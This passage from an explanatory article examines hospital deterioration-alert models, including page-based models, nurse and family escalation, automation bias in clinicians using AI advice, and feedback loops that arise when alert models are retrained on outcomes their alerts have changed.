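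But the model works only if someone has sent a page. In the 2026 data, 12.6% of deteriorations had no page in the preceding 24 hours, 28.3% had none in the preceding 12, and 53.8% had none in the preceding six. Arvelo and colleagues tested accuracy only on hospital stays with at least one page in the prediction window. If patients without a page in the 12-hour window are counted as misses, the message model's sensitivity falls from 14% to about 10% (calculated).

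A model that reads pages can still fail for some of the same reasons as other models. Steitz and colleagues quote one page that contains only a blood pressure, "BP 90/63", so a faulty cuff could mislead both a message model and a vital-sign score. Staff at Vanderbilt send most clinical pages through the electronic record, so both models lose their input if the record goes down. A nurse shortage could also reduce the input to both, since a nurse with too many patients may skip a round of vital signs and send fewer pages.

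Even a correct alert may add little if a doctor has already learned of the problem from the page. Steitz and colleagues don't know whether their model finds new concerns or ones the team was already dealing with. The model would be most useful when a doctor hasn't answered a page, or when several people have each reported something minor. Rapid response calls, which staff make when they are worried, made up 66% of the deteriorations in the 2023 study and 52% in the 2026 study. A model trained on them learns partly to predict when staff will call for help. To limit this, Arvelo and colleagues left out pages from the three hours before a deterioration, but they accept that earlier pages may still have contained hints of a planned call.

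Another source of data is how nurses use the record. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, a trial protocol, describes the CONCERN score, which uses patterns in nurses' documentation as a sign that they are watching a patient more closely. It appears to be the nurse-documentation score from the randomized trial that found lower mortality. An extra set of normal vital signs at 3 a.m. adds no points to NEWS2, but it can show that a nurse was worried enough to check. CONCERN still depends on a nurse noticing something and having time to act on it.

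### A person as the second route

If a second model depends on staff worry, the hospital can also let worried staff call the team directly. In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) point out that nurses often recognize deterioration by intuition rather than from routine measurements. They reviewed research on what triggers that worry, so that nurses could put it into words and get help sooner. Arvelo and colleagues list signs, taken from other studies, that seldom reach an alert model, including agitation, difficulty speaking and pain that treatment doesn't control.

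Hospitals can give families the same right to call. A daughter who visits every day may realize that her mother's confusion is new, while a nurse who met the patient an hour ago may think she is always like that. Neither call depends on the record, the training labels or the messaging software, so the nurse or the daughter can still call when both models have stopped working.

People can miss a deteriorating patient for reasons of their own. Nobody may be in the room at 4 a.m., and a patient can feel and look well while her blood results get worse. Nurses also hesitate to call when they are unsure of themselves. The North Chicago hospital removes one obstacle by letting nurses call out of general concern, without waiting for a number to justify it.

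There is little direct evidence on how a person's misses overlap with an alert model's, but one large study covers diagnosis. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases, using 40,762 diagnoses from the physicians. A physician or model counted as catching a case if the correct diagnosis was among their top five diagnoses.

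The models missed between 34% and 54% of the cases. Most of the models were more accurate than the average physician, but individual physicians still caught 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model missed, and groups of five physicians caught 55% to 65%. Physicians missed 49% of cases, and the models caught 31% to 51% of those. Two models were more likely to give the same top diagnosis than a physician and a model were, and the difference was largest when both were wrong.

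The errors still weren't independent. Physicians missed 49% of all cases but 62% to 70% of the cases that a model missed (calculated), so cases that were hard for a model tended to be hard for people too. Zöller and colleagues caution that editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, so the benefit in ordinary practice is probably smaller. All five models are now several generations old, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

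A nurse on a ward could differ from an alert model more than these physicians differed from the language models. In the study, the physicians and the models had the same written case, so their differences came from how they used the information. A nurse also has information the model lacks, such as the patient's colour and how the patient answers a question. That is a reason for optimism, though diagnosing a written case is a different task from noticing that someone is getting worse.

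### How independence erodes in use

A person and a model may fail on different patients when a hospital tests them separately, but on the same patients once one has the other's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested collaboration between 70 clinicians and a customized GPT-4. In one group, the model gave its diagnoses before the clinician did. In the other, the clinician answered first and pasted those answers into the model along with the case.

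*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the model in both groups was instructed to analyze the case before considering the physician's input. The researchers sampled 29 cases from each group. The model's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model answered second and 3% when it answered first. For the clinician's recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

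Everett and colleagues decided on this comparison only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and they describe the study's findings as hypothesis-generating. The overlap also includes correct diagnoses, so it doesn't measure shared errors. Clinicians scored 85% when the model answered first and 82% when it answered second, against 75% with conventional resources. But a model that repeats a clinician's list is less likely to suggest a diagnosis the clinician overlooked.

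Message models receive clinicians' opinions as input, unlike ordinary alert models. If an Epic alert prompts a nurse to page a doctor, the message model receives that page and may then alert as well. When the Epic index misses a patient, it doesn't prompt a page. Vanderbilt began using the index in July 2020, and Arvelo and colleagues tested their model on hospital stays after June 2020, so some of the pages may have been responses to the index. If so, the two models would look more alike than if staff couldn't see the index. A hospital that added a message model to a busy alert system could expect the same effect.

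Clinicians can also copy a model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

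Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They also chose the correct diagnosis less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the scores cover all six cases and the planted errors did no harm in the other three, the loss on the three affected cases was about twice as large.

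Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

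These studies tested wrong advice, whereas a missed patient on a ward produces no advice. Even so, a nurse with a vague worry about a patient might wait for the next round of vital signs instead of calling, because neither model has raised an alert. The hospital would then lose the nurse's call, which was the most likely way to catch a patient both models missed. How often this happens is uncertain.

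The obvious protection is to get the clinician's and the model's judgements before revealing either. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to judge first or in parallel with the model, and to take a disagreement to a second, uninvolved clinician, since deferring to either side would erode the independence that the hospital measured. On a ward, a nurse could record whether she is worried when she enters the vital signs, before the screen shows a score. A "yes" would trigger a review whatever the models' outputs. This takes a few seconds per patient, though nurses may start clicking "no" automatically if answering "yes" leads to too many needless reviews.

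### Learning from outcomes that alerts have changed

Retraining can also make two models more alike or less useful as a pair. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* explains that clinical models tend to lose accuracy as patients, treatments and record systems change. Vendors therefore have good reason to retrain them on recent records, but if alerts work, those records show what happened to patients after clinicians intervened. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a prediction can change treatment and therefore the outcome it was meant to predict.

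Suppose 200 patients have a rising breathing rate, and 100 of them would deteriorate without help. Model B estimates their risk at 50%, which is above its threshold of 40%, so it alerts for all 200. But model B is in a silent trial, so only model A's alerts reach staff. Model A alerts for 80 of the 100 patients who would deteriorate, and clinicians prevent 40 deteriorations. The records now show 60 deteriorations among the 200 patients, or 30%.

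If the vendor retrains model B on these records, the model may learn that a rising breathing rate carries a 30% risk and stop alerting for the whole group. Both models would then miss the 20 patients whom model A missed, although nothing about those patients has changed. During an outage of model A, none of the 100 patients would get an alert. Model B could still look well calibrated on recent data, because the records show a 30% risk. This problem gets worse as model A's alerts prevent more deteriorations.

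With sepsis labels, alerts can have the opposite effect, because model B learns to agree with model A from the orders that follow A's alerts. In either case, the models still make separate decisions at the bedside, but one has affected the data the other learned from.

A vendor could train model B only on records from before model A went live, but those records get older each year. It could also leave out patients whom clinicians treated after an alert, but this would remove many of the sickest patients. Including data on which patients were treated helps only if the records capture treatment reliably. Retraining the two models at different times at least prevents both from changing at once.

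A hospital that runs a learned score can avoid part of the problem by keeping NEWS2 as the other model. NEWS2's points are fixed, so they don't change when alerts prevent deteriorations. It would still give 2 points for a breathing rate of 22 after the learned score had stopped counting that rate as a risk. But NEWS2 can't adapt when patients or treatments change, and it still depends on a nurse to count the breaths.
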